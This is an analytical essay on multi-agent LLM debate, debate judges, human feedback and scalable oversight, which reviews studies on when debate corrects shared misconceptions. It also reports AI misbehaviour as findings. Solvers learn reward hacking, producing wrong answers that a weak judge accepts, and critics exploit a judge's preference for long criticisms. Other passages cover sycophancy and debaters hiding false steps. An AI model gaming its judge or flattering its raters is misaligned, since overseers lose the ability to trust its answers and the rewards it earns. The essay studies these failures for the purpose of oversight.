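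Even a good critique raises the expected belief by less each round, because *S* keeps growing. With δ fixed at 0.4, the expected belief would rise by 0.04 in the first round, 0.027 in the second and 0.02 in the third. It would reach about 0.76 after ten rounds, with more than half of the gain in the first three. Liu and colleagues prove that the gain they can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The copies also read increasingly similar material, so their answers become more correlated and a vote among them becomes less useful. This could explain why debates often do best after a round or two and then stall or get worse. It is also consistent with Batra and colleagues' finding that, after a long debate on disputed questions, three copies were equivalent to barely more than one independent voter.

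### Whether the better argument wins

The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about persuasion, and a small calculation makes this visible. Suppose a share *p* of the copies holds the right answer. In each round, every copy meets one other at random. If the two disagree, a copy with the right answer switches to the wrong one with probability *k*, and a copy with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*·*k*. The number *a* measures how much more persuasive the right answer is. The expected change in the share of correct copies is then

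(*a* − 1) × *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If *a* is 1, debate changes nothing on average, however much the copies talk. The theorem of Choi and colleagues covers this case, since it gives every answer the same pull. Useful confidence or a good critique makes *a* larger than 1. A shared misconception makes it smaller than 1, because the false answer fits what the models already believe and the true one seems odd. Hu and colleagues in effect assume that *a* is larger than 1 for every question. All these results are compatible because they assume different values of *a*.

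The gain also depends on the last two factors. If *a* is 1.5 and *k* is 20%, a group gains 2.5 percentage points in a round when half the copies are right, but less than half a point when only 5% are. When every copy believes the myth, the change is zero for any value of *a*, because no copy argues for the right answer. Exchange is therefore most useful where opinion is divided, and does little to correct errors that nearly all the models share.

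The switching rates that Hao and colleagues measured for GPT-4o give a rough estimate of *a* for a real model. When copies saw only each other's answers, wrong copies switched to the right answer at about 1.4 times the rate at which correct copies switched to a wrong one. When they also read the reasoning, this ratio fell to about 1.25, so right answers still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

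The advantage made individual copies more accurate but did not change the accuracy of the majority vote. The theory can explain both results, because exchange corrects individual copies but also makes their errors more alike, so a vote gains less from combining their answers.

An average value of *a* also hides differences between questions. A reader can check each step of a mathematical solution, which should give the correct one an advantage. When models dispute a fact they know only from text, there may be no steps to check, and the familiar answer may sound more convincing than the true one. Debate could therefore raise accuracy in algebra and lower it on questions like the one about the tongue. Researchers need ground truth to measure whether right answers are more persuasive on a given kind of question.

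## Changing who debates and by what rules

Most of the weak results for consensus-seeking debate come from copies of one model that read each other's answers and then answer again. Researchers have tried to improve on this by mixing different models, giving the debaters different goals, protecting minority answers and bringing in outside evidence. Each change helps in some cases, but the hardest case for all of them is when every debater starts with the same wrong belief.

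### Different models and assigned roles

A developer can make debaters differ by using models with different training or, more cheaply, by assigning roles to copies of one model, such as a physiologist and a skeptic. A role can change how a copy argues and what it focuses on, but it doesn't change the weights, so if the model learned the tongue map myth in training, the copy acting as a physiologist has learned it too.

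In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With GPT-4o-mini, the protocol of Du and colleagues, which assigns no roles, averaged 74.3%. ChatEval, which gives copies of the model different roles, averaged 74.8%. Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" and a "devil" argue before a judge, averaged 67.5%. The comparison shows no clear benefit from assigning roles, but it is not a clean test because the methods also differ in other ways. A single copy of GPT-4o-mini told to think step by step averaged 77.0%.

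The researchers then mixed two models, choosing at random whether GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B would answer at each turn. Under the protocol of Du and colleagues, the mix averaged 76.7%, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini debating itself and 69.9% for Llama debating itself. Mixing also beat the stronger model debating itself in two of the three other methods they tried, though by only 0.3 points in one of those two.

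Even so, the best mixed debate did no better than a single copy of GPT-4o-mini thinking step by step. On the seven benchmarks where voting is possible, a majority vote over GPT-4o-mini's own samples averaged 80.4%, and the mixed debate averaged 80.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, because the simple debate protocol did not include an instruction to reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues found that adding this instruction improved mixed debates as well.

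Most of the gain from mixing the two models came from questions that only one of them had solved in its own debates. On questions that both had failed, the mixed group usually failed too.

Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared different models that did not communicate with repeated samples of one model. Three models estimated a person's weight, an object's mass or a product's price from photographs, with 100 photographs for each task. On average, the median of three estimates, one from each model, was more accurate than 68% of individual estimates. Drawing many samples at higher temperatures took more computation and did not significantly improve accuracy.

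The median of three estimates is always one of the three, so the group can't beat its best member on any single photograph. The median helps by ignoring the most extreme guess. For one photograph, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 underestimated the weight and Llama 3.2 overestimated it. Talebirad and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that the AI models' errors are only weakly correlated and center on the true value, which leaves out any bias they all share.

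A mixed group is therefore more likely to include a model that has learned that the whole tongue tastes sweetness, though perhaps not by much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Mixing makes no difference if none of the models has learned it.

### Winning, agreeing or finding out

A second reply to the objection is that the rules of debate are at fault. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competition rewards debaters for winning and consensus-seeking rewards them for agreeing, but that neither rewards them for finding the truth.

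In a competitive debate, a debater gains whenever the judge accepts its answer, right or wrong. Suppose both debaters always claim that the evidence clearly supports them. The judge learns nothing from these claims and does best to ignore them, and then neither debater can gain by saying something else. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing course alone. Chen and colleagues prove that competition by itself doesn't guarantee a better decision than the judge would have made without the debate. Competition can also produce informative debates, and they accept that other experiments have found them.

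Consensus-seeking loses information in a different way. Suppose a judge starts at even odds that a solution contains an error. One debater finds a suspicious step that multiplies those odds by six, and the other finds a point in the solution's favor that halves them. A judge who hears both arrives at odds of 3 to 1 for an error. If the debaters report only what they agree on, the judge hears neither point and stays at even odds. An ideal judge never benefits from losing evidence, and is worse off if that evidence would have changed the verdict.

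A transcript that Zhang and colleagues published shows that models may change their answers on very little evidence. Three copies of a model were asked what someone having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer, although none of them had given a new reason for it.

The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose is a judged debate with collaborative instructions. They tested it on the task of deciding whether another model's response contains an error:

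1. Two models each reach a verdict separately. If the verdicts match, that verdict stands and there is no debate.
2. If they differ, each model defends one verdict, but its instructions describe the goal as finding the truth together. It lists tests that could settle the matter and applies them to both sides.
3. Each model supports its claims with quotations from the task. A program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the original text exactly.
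4. Each model also acknowledges the other's strongest correct point, names a possible flaw in its own argument, and states its confidence.
5. A judge, which is the same model as one of the debaters, reads the exchange and decides.

The check in step 3 catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the claim. The protocol changes only the models' instructions and doesn't reward them for being informative. Chen and colleagues suggest training with such a reward as future work. Their theory ranks collaborative debate first, consensus-seeking second and competition last, but this ranking partly follows from the definitions, which assume the worst equilibrium for competition and the best one for the other two.

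In the main experiment, the models checked about 420 GPT-4 responses for errors, and 62% contained one. Chen and colleagues scored the models with F2, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct and gives more weight to catching errors. In ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, collaborative debate beat the better single model by an average of 2.1 or 2.6 points, depending on which model was the judge. Competitive debate scored 10 or 19 points below the better single model, partly because it made models argue even when they had reached the same verdict. Skipping those debates raised its score, but it still scored lower than collaborative debate.

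A perfect judge, who picked the right verdict whenever either model had it, would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair of models and the task. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have complementary knowledge. But each verdict has only two options, so a perfect judge choosing between a model's answer and a coin toss would also remove about half of the model's errors.

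Chen and colleagues report their gains in F2, not as a share of that potential. Their published scores are enough to calculate how many verdicts were wrong, and the table gives these numbers for one run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. Where there was a judge, it was GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Errors missed | False alarms | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 31 | 121 | 152 |
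| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 33 | 117 | 150 |
| Competitive debate | 118 | 63 | 181 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Collaborative debate | 14 | 138 | 152 |

When the two models debated collaboratively, they missed fewer errors than either did alone, but they raised enough extra false alarms to cancel the gain. The pair therefore achieved none of the reduction in wrong verdicts that a perfect judge would have. Across all six pairings in the main results, collaborative debate produced between 2% fewer and 11% more wrong verdicts than the better model alone.

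A reviewer who would rather check a sound response than miss a faulty one may still prefer collaborative debate. But F2 penalizes missed faults so heavily that marking every response as faulty would have scored about 89, compared with 86.3 for collaborative debate in this run. Collaborative debate's higher score is therefore weak evidence that the debaters had become better at telling sound responses from faulty ones.

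The new rules also depended on the debaters being different models. When both were copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate had a lower average F2 than one copy working alone. Because step 1 skips the debate when the verdicts match, two models that both accept the tongue map would never discuss it.

### Protecting a minority that may be right

Other methods try to stop a majority from overwhelming a correct minority. Estornell and Liu, whose theory treats repeated answers as separate evidence, remove nearly identical responses before the next round. In the earlier example, reading four responses for "the tip" and one for "all of it" cut a model's confidence in the right answer from 90% to 25%. If pruning leaves one response on each side, their effects cancel and the model's confidence stays at 90%.

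Pruning can also remove useful confirmation. If four models separately work out that a chest holds 595 gems, their agreement is good evidence, but pruning leaves only one of the four responses. Estornell and Liu also have a model look for misconceptions in the responses and refute them. This works if the model can identify the misconception, but one that has learned the tongue map as fact may wrongly change the only accurate response.

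Zhu and colleagues, who trained models to state suitable confidence, also tried to include minority answers in the debate from the start. They sampled ten answers from a model and kept five, with as many distinct answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of the five was right on 91% of questions, compared with 79% for five drawn at random. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 90% and 74%.

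The final answers improved much less. Starting with more varied answers raised average accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points over ordinary debate, but only by about one point over a simple majority vote. The right answer was more often among the answers, but the group often failed to choose it.

If 5% of a model's samples give the answer "all of it", the chance of getting that answer at least once is 23% with five samples and 40% with ten. Extra sampling can therefore find an answer that the model rarely produces, but not one it never produces.

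Confidence scores could help a group of models choose among its answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to combine answers without rewarding them for suitable confidence, because some of the gain they reported might have come from the extra training itself. When both versions started from varied answers, the one rewarded for suitable confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by one to two points on average. If the models share a misconception, though, the familiar answer is likely to get higher scores.

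*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases trust on past results instead of stated confidence. Each of three debaters has a memory of earlier debates and whether the answers were right. When the group is divided, the memory mostly supplies similar debates that reached the right answer. When the group largely agrees, it supplies more varied cases, which may include some where a majority was wrong. The system also labels a debater's message high confidence if similar messages from that debater were usually right, and low confidence if they were usually wrong.

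The method had the highest average accuracy across four benchmarks for each of three small models. It beat ordinary debate by 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9 for Qwen3-8B and 2.1 for Gemma-3-4B. The results are more telling on questions that most debaters initially got wrong, where Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 18% to 29% in economics and from 17% to 27% in engineering. The confidence labels also made correct debaters less likely to switch to a wrong answer. On the engineering questions, they did so in 26% of cases with the labels and 41% without.

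The group still failed on more than 70% of those questions, and the improvement relied on ground truth, because Jin and colleagues filled the memory with debates on benchmark questions whose answers they knew. They note that a verifier could supply this information instead, and they warn that a memory of mistaken debates could reinforce a false consensus. If a loop recorded its own majority answers as correct, it would record every dissent as a failure, and debaters using the memory would learn to distrust the minority that the method is meant to protect.

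A memory can help even when every debater believes the tongue map, if the memory contains a related case in which the familiar answer turned out to be wrong. The correction then comes from whoever checked that earlier answer.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that replaces the final vote with an adjudicator. AgentAuditor splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean roughly the same thing, producing a tree that branches wherever the models diverge. At each branch, the adjudicator sees the steps that led there and the next few steps on each side, then picks the side with better facts and logic. Comparing two steps is often easier than solving the whole problem or reading every solution in full.

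An ordinary model acting as judge may favor a branch just because more debaters support it. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the adjudicator on past cases in which the majority was wrong and at least one model was right, and rewarded it for choosing the correct minority's branch. The largest gains in accuracy they report are 5 percentage points over a majority vote and 3 over an ordinary judge model.

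If the adjudicator is trained only on cases where the minority was right, it might learn to favor small groups instead of good arguments, because it could see how many models supported each branch. If majorities are right in 80% of disputed cases, an adjudicator that always sided with the minority would be wrong at least 80% of the time. Selecting the training cases also requires known answers.

If one model dissents on the tongue question, the adjudicator could compare "textbooks show sweetness at the tip" with "sugar on the back of the tongue tastes sweet" and choose the observation. If all the models reason from the tongue map, no branch of the tree leads to the right answer.

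### Evidence that the debaters did not bring

A group of models that shares a wrong belief needs outside information to correct it. Retrieval provides this by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant passages to the models' prompts. Models can also use tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code. A proof checker rejects a formal proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules. These sources can correct even a unanimous group. For example, running a program can show that it crashes even if every model approved it.

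In experiments, the value of extra information depended on what the models were missing. Talebirad and colleagues had three models estimate prices from photographs with and without the product's title. Adding the title cut the average relative error of the median estimate from 88% to 45%, probably because the photograph often did not make clear what the product was. In the other two tasks, giving the models a person's height or an object's dimensions did not significantly change the error. Those facts indicate size, but not a person's build or an object's material. The experiment measured the value of the information alone, since the models did not debate.

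Chen and colleagues tested their collaborative debate protocol with and without its quotation check. Without the check, F2 fell from 89.0 to 88.3 on checking facts against a source text, but rose from 79.7 to 80.5 on deciding whether questions were answerable, which depends mostly on general knowledge. Both versions had the same source text in the prompt, so these small differences measure the effect of checking quotations, not of having the text.

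Among the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, only AgentVerse runs the programs its models write and lets them use the results. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 85.6% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. A single copy of the model thinking step by step solved 78.0%, and the other four debate methods solved between 63% and 74%. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, AgentVerse solved 58.9% and the single copy 62.3%. With Llama-3.1-70B, AgentVerse solved fewer problems than a single copy on both benchmarks. Running code therefore didn't guarantee an improvement, and the HumanEval gain may not be due to code execution alone, because AgentVerse also assigns roles and reaches decisions differently from the other methods.

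A check can also miss errors if it tests the wrong thing. If the models misunderstand a programming task in the same way and write their own tests, a wrong program may pass. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the models correctly translated the original problem into a formal statement.

Retrieval has a similar weakness on the question about the tongue. A search may find a physiology review that rejects the map, or it may find more schoolbooks that print it. In the second case, the models may treat the same evidence they learned from as new confirmation. Tasting sugar water is a better test because its result doesn't depend on what anyone has written.

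Someone also has to decide when to check. The collaborative protocol and AgentAuditor both focus on disputed points, which is a natural choice but misses misconceptions that all the models share. In the earlier example where one fifth of questions were misleading, the unanimous answers of five models were wrong 20% of the time. A developer who checked only disputed answers would find none of these errors, but checking ten of the unanimous answers at random would give an 89% chance of finding at least one.

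## Human judges and human feedback

People enter the loop at its third step, where they can do three jobs. They can judge which side of a debate is right, compare finished answers and pick the better one, or say what they want on questions of value, which no measurement could settle. A training program may store all three as the same kind of record, one text preferred to another, even though a preference that is excellent evidence of what people want can be poor evidence about a factual question.

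### How a weak judge might settle a hard question

Judged debate rests on the hope that a person can referee a dispute they could not have settled alone. Irving and colleagues picture the case for an answer as a tree, in which the answer rests on several claims, each of those on further claims, and so on. If every claim rests on ten others and the tree is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom. In a debate, the opponent attacks one claim, the defender supports it, and the opponent attacks one of the supporting claims. After six exchanges they reach a single small claim that the judge can check. The judge never sees the other 999,999, but an opponent who wanted to win would have attacked one of them if it had been weaker.

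Their clearest example is counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob chooses again. After about 30 splits, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime and whether Alice's sums add up.

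The same idea has a counterpart in complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require. In this version, the judge is a program that can do only quick checks. Alone, it can answer only questions it can solve quickly. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a large sudoku. With two opposing debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes deciding who wins from a given position in a board game with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because real debaters miss good moves and real judges make mistakes.

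Irving and colleagues used images to test the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and claimed different values for it, one of them honestly. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, so making a debater commit to one answer matters a good deal. The liar also could not fake a pixel. The researchers stress that debate needs evidence of this kind, and that arguing about a coin toss is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

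### When nobody can find the false step

Bob wins the debate about primes because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. But some arguments contain a mistake that even an able and honest opponent can't find. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with the question of whether a particular number is prime.

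Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides all the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Quick tests can show Bob that the number isn't prime without finding a factor. To say which range contains the factor, he would have to factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time for well-chosen numbers of this size. If he challenges a range at random, he has a one in a thousand chance of picking the right one. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

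Here Bob could explain the quick test to the judge instead, but a dispute about a long engineering plan or a body of medical evidence may have no such test.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then dispute one of his estimates, and the debate continues on that part. If neither of them can tell which of the thousand ranges contains the factor, Bob can give each claim a probability of 99.9%, and Alice has no way to pick out the estimate that is badly wrong. Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice, with the computing power she has, can't tell them from the truth.

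The protocol protects an honest Bob only if the two sides have comparable computing power, the judge can settle the small questions at the end, and the correct answer has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. Alice's argument about the thousand ranges is not stable. If each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all thousand are true is only about 37%. That helps when Alice is wrong, but an honest prover whose true conclusion depends on a thousand separate steps would face the same doubt. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

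The human judge's final decision in a debate may not be a simple check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that breaking up a vague research question often produces smaller questions that are still vague, such as how much weight one experiment deserves. Debate protocols that break up questions assume that one person can answer each smaller question correctly, but experts may disagree about the answers.

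### Judges who couldn't see the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed debaters science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Each question about a story had one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and two copies of a model defended the two answers for three rounds. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

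Model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time with no help. In a third condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the sessions. Model judges were right 54% of the time with consultancy. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A persuasive debater arguing for the wrong answer does less harm when an equally persuasive one argues for the right answer. When human judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument for the right one, usually with badly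 chosen quotations.

Selecting arguments only approximates training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates about the same kind of stories, using the judge's confidence as the reward and no correct answers. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no similar gain. However, most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read one case for each side, written by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing both sides, and less from rebuttal.

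Hiding a text from the judge favours debate, because the debaters then have information the judge needs. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when a text was hidden, and even then giving the judge the text worked better. On the other tasks, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

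In the same study, when a consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were about as likely to believe it when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges caught many more of its mistakes but sometimes rejected a correct answer. A loop that trained the model on these verdicts would therefore reinforce fewer of its own errors with debate than with a consultant.

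### Judges who start with a wrong belief

People usually come to real disputes with an opinion, unlike readers judging a story they haven't seen. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical of those views. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, talked with either two debaters or one consultant, then judged the claims again. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite.

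Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Skeptical and mainstream participants both gained about 7 points from debate. Skeptical participants also gained 5 points from consultancy, so the advantage of debate was not statistically significant for them.

In the published figures for mainstream participants, debate's advantage over consultancy came from helping people keep judgments that were already right. They abandoned only 13% of their right judgments after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultation. Debate corrected about 43% of their wrong judgments and consultancy about 42%, even though the consultant was wrong half the time. When the consultant argued for a falsehood to participants who had the right answer, half of them abandoned it.

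*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten topics that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers arranged for roughly half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, for example that no supersonic airliner ever existed. Someone who believes this will probably also believe that American policy on such aircraft in the 1970s concerned only research, when it restricted an existing market. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each, and each participant judged only one debate.

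| Human judges | Before or without debate | After debate | Before or without consultant | After consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain of 16 points in the last row is statistically significant but calls for some caution. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, whose starting score was 10 points below that of the consultancy group. After the sessions, the debate group led by 9 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. Another group in the same study, whose members also read a debate but then discussed it together, improved from 52% to 63%, although that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

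Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included a reflection control, in which people think again without hearing from any model. In experiments with models, reflection alone accounted for a large share of the changes. The comparison with consultancy shows that debate is better than one-sided advice, but it doesn't show how much people would have improved on their own.

Both accuracy after debate and the quality of the judges' evidence fall from each row of the table to the next. Khan's judges had quotations verified by a program, Rahman's had cited sources, and Carro's had two short, confident accounts from the same model. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that weaker evidence explains the drop in accuracy, but the pattern fits the warning about the coin.

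Several judges did better than one when they voted. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read a debate, weighting each verdict by the person's confidence, and the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63% when they began talking and 62% when they finished. As in the Zurich experiment, the results favored keeping people's judgments independent.

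People's confidence after the debate also helped predict whether their judgments were correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments with confidence ratings of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but just over a quarter of the judgments remained. A developer could use such a filter to choose training data, although a quarter of the selected judgments would still be wrong.

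### Can a model judge in a person's place?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers will be tempted to use a model instead. Carro and colleagues tested this on the same debates. When the judges received no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not statistically significant). The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48%, so a developer would have done better to ask it directly, without the debate.

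The researchers also gave model judges false beliefs by writing them into the judges' instructions. Debate rarely corrected these beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the largest correction, rose from 4% to 20%. A model told to hold a belief may only be following the instruction, so these judges may not represent people who are sincerely mistaken very well.

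Groups of model judges behaved much like the debating groups in earlier experiments. When three copies of Claude discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 26% of cases and a wrong one in 18%. With three different models, they gave up a right answer less often (19%) than a wrong one (26%). Forcing the copies of Claude to agree lowered the group's accuracy from 49% to 44%.

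According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one found that debate worked best at any fixed gap in ability. All four worked less well as the gap widened.

### Rewarding what people like

Most human feedback involves no debate, and the raters' mistakes become part of the reward. If a user writes "sweetness is at the tip of the tongue, isn't it?", a rater may prefer a friendly answer that agrees over a correction, especially if the rater also learned the tongue map. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting habit of telling people what they want to hear.

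Training can also exaggerate the raters' preference. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer "the tip" to "all of it". A standard reward model gives the two answers scores that differ by the logarithm of those odds, ln(0.7/0.3). Training then looks for a model that scores well without straying too far from the original. In the usual formulation, the best such model gives answer *y* with a probability proportional to

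*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where *p*₀ is the original model's probability, *r* is the score, and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior. Suppose the original model gave the two answers equally often. If β is 1, the new model gives the myth 70% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. If β is 0.2, the odds become (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and the new model gives the myth almost 99% of the time. The 30% of raters who knew better have almost no influence on the result.

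A model trained this way also learns to persuade, and current systems are very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, who included championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

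The AI's advantage apparently came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This doesn't show that the AI's claims were false, but a rater who is impressed by many facts and has no time to check them is rewarding quantity, whether or not the facts are true.

An opponent could point out what is wrong with an impressive answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model to solve mathematical problems while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a second copy of the solver criticized it first and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

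Without the critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted (reward hacking). With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on known answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training in time.

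The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, and they think this kind of exploitation is probably the default when nothing restrains the players. In a similar experiment they mention, by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the exploitation got worse. Debate can therefore make a weak judge's rewards more reliable, but only after someone has noticed and blocked the debaters' ways of cheating, which was much easier here because the answers were known.

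### Agreement about values

Suppose a town is considering a tax on sugary drinks. How much less of them people would drink is a factual question, even if the answer is uncertain. Whether the town should influence what people drink at all is a question of value. On that question, the residents' agreement is a large part of what makes a decision acceptable, not a substitute for some hidden correct answer.

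Language models can help people find such agreement. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas machine", which takes a group's written opinions on a political question and drafts several statements on the group's behalf. It predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticize the statement, and the system revises it. The system succeeds if the members endorse the result.

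That is a sensible goal for a statement about values, but it doesn't test any factual claims in the statement. If a group of parents all believe the tongue map, they may happily endorse a statement that schools should teach children where each taste is located. The statement would express their shared wish for children to learn about the body, but it would also be based on a mistake. A loop that stored it as a good answer would train the model on the mistake as well as the wish.

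Debate about values has a related weakness. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studies debates on subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have ground truth. In one case the judge has the persona of a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice, which gives a debater trying to win a strong incentive to argue for revenge. Without ground truth, researchers can't use the judge's accuracy to detect flattery, but they could check whether the same model argues the opposite to a forgiving judge.

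If people guide the loop on questions of value, the choice of people matters a great deal, and a second group may legitimately prefer a different answer. On a factual question, disagreement between groups is a sign that somebody is wrong. Training data that record only which answer won don't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

### When the judge believes the myth too

Suppose two debaters and their judge have all learned the myth of the tongue map. In the original game nobody assigns the debaters a side, and Irving and colleagues allow both to give the same answer, so both say "the tip". Neither has a reason to dispute it, since each believes it and expects the judge to believe it too. The judge can only reward the debater who explains the myth better.

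The experiments with human judges avoided this situation because Khan's and Carro's teams supplied both answers and made sure that one was right, so a debater always argued for the correct answer. The loop lacks this small but important piece of ground truth. If the models proposed the answers themselves, the debate might be between "the tip" and "the sides", and the judge would have to choose between two wrong answers.

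Rahman's experiment suggests a partial remedy. Its participants judged whether a claim was true or false, and one debater always had to argue that it was false. Under that rule, a debater would have to attack the tongue map even if that debater believed it and whoever proposed it didn't know it was a myth. This is an advantage over consensus-seeking debate.

The advocate may argue poorly, though. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argue better for what they believe, and here the model has to argue against its belief. If it has no evidence against the map, it will have to invent some or argue in generalities, and the judge will be right to be unconvinced. The judge is also biased from the start. Irving and colleagues discuss a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and they cite research showing that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions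 they like, whether or not the logic is valid.

Proposed remedies include using several judges, giving more weight to better ones, training people to judge, and finding out which kinds of question people judge badly. Several judges won't help if they all learned the same false belief at school. The last remedy would help, but it requires a set of questions with known answers.

The outlook is better if one debater knows the truth. In Rahman's study, people who started out wrong changed their minds after a good share of the debates. On the tongue question, that debater could also suggest the sugar-water test, which a person can carry out but a language model without a laboratory can't. None of the experiments described above let the judges make their own observations.

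### What people can add, and how much of it there is

Human feedback is most valuable when it contributes an observation made outside the models' text, because that can correct an error every model shares. Reading more text is a weaker substitute. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who checked GPT-4's answers by doing research online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The web pages may have repeated the errors, or the participants may have noticed mainly what supported the answer they had already read.

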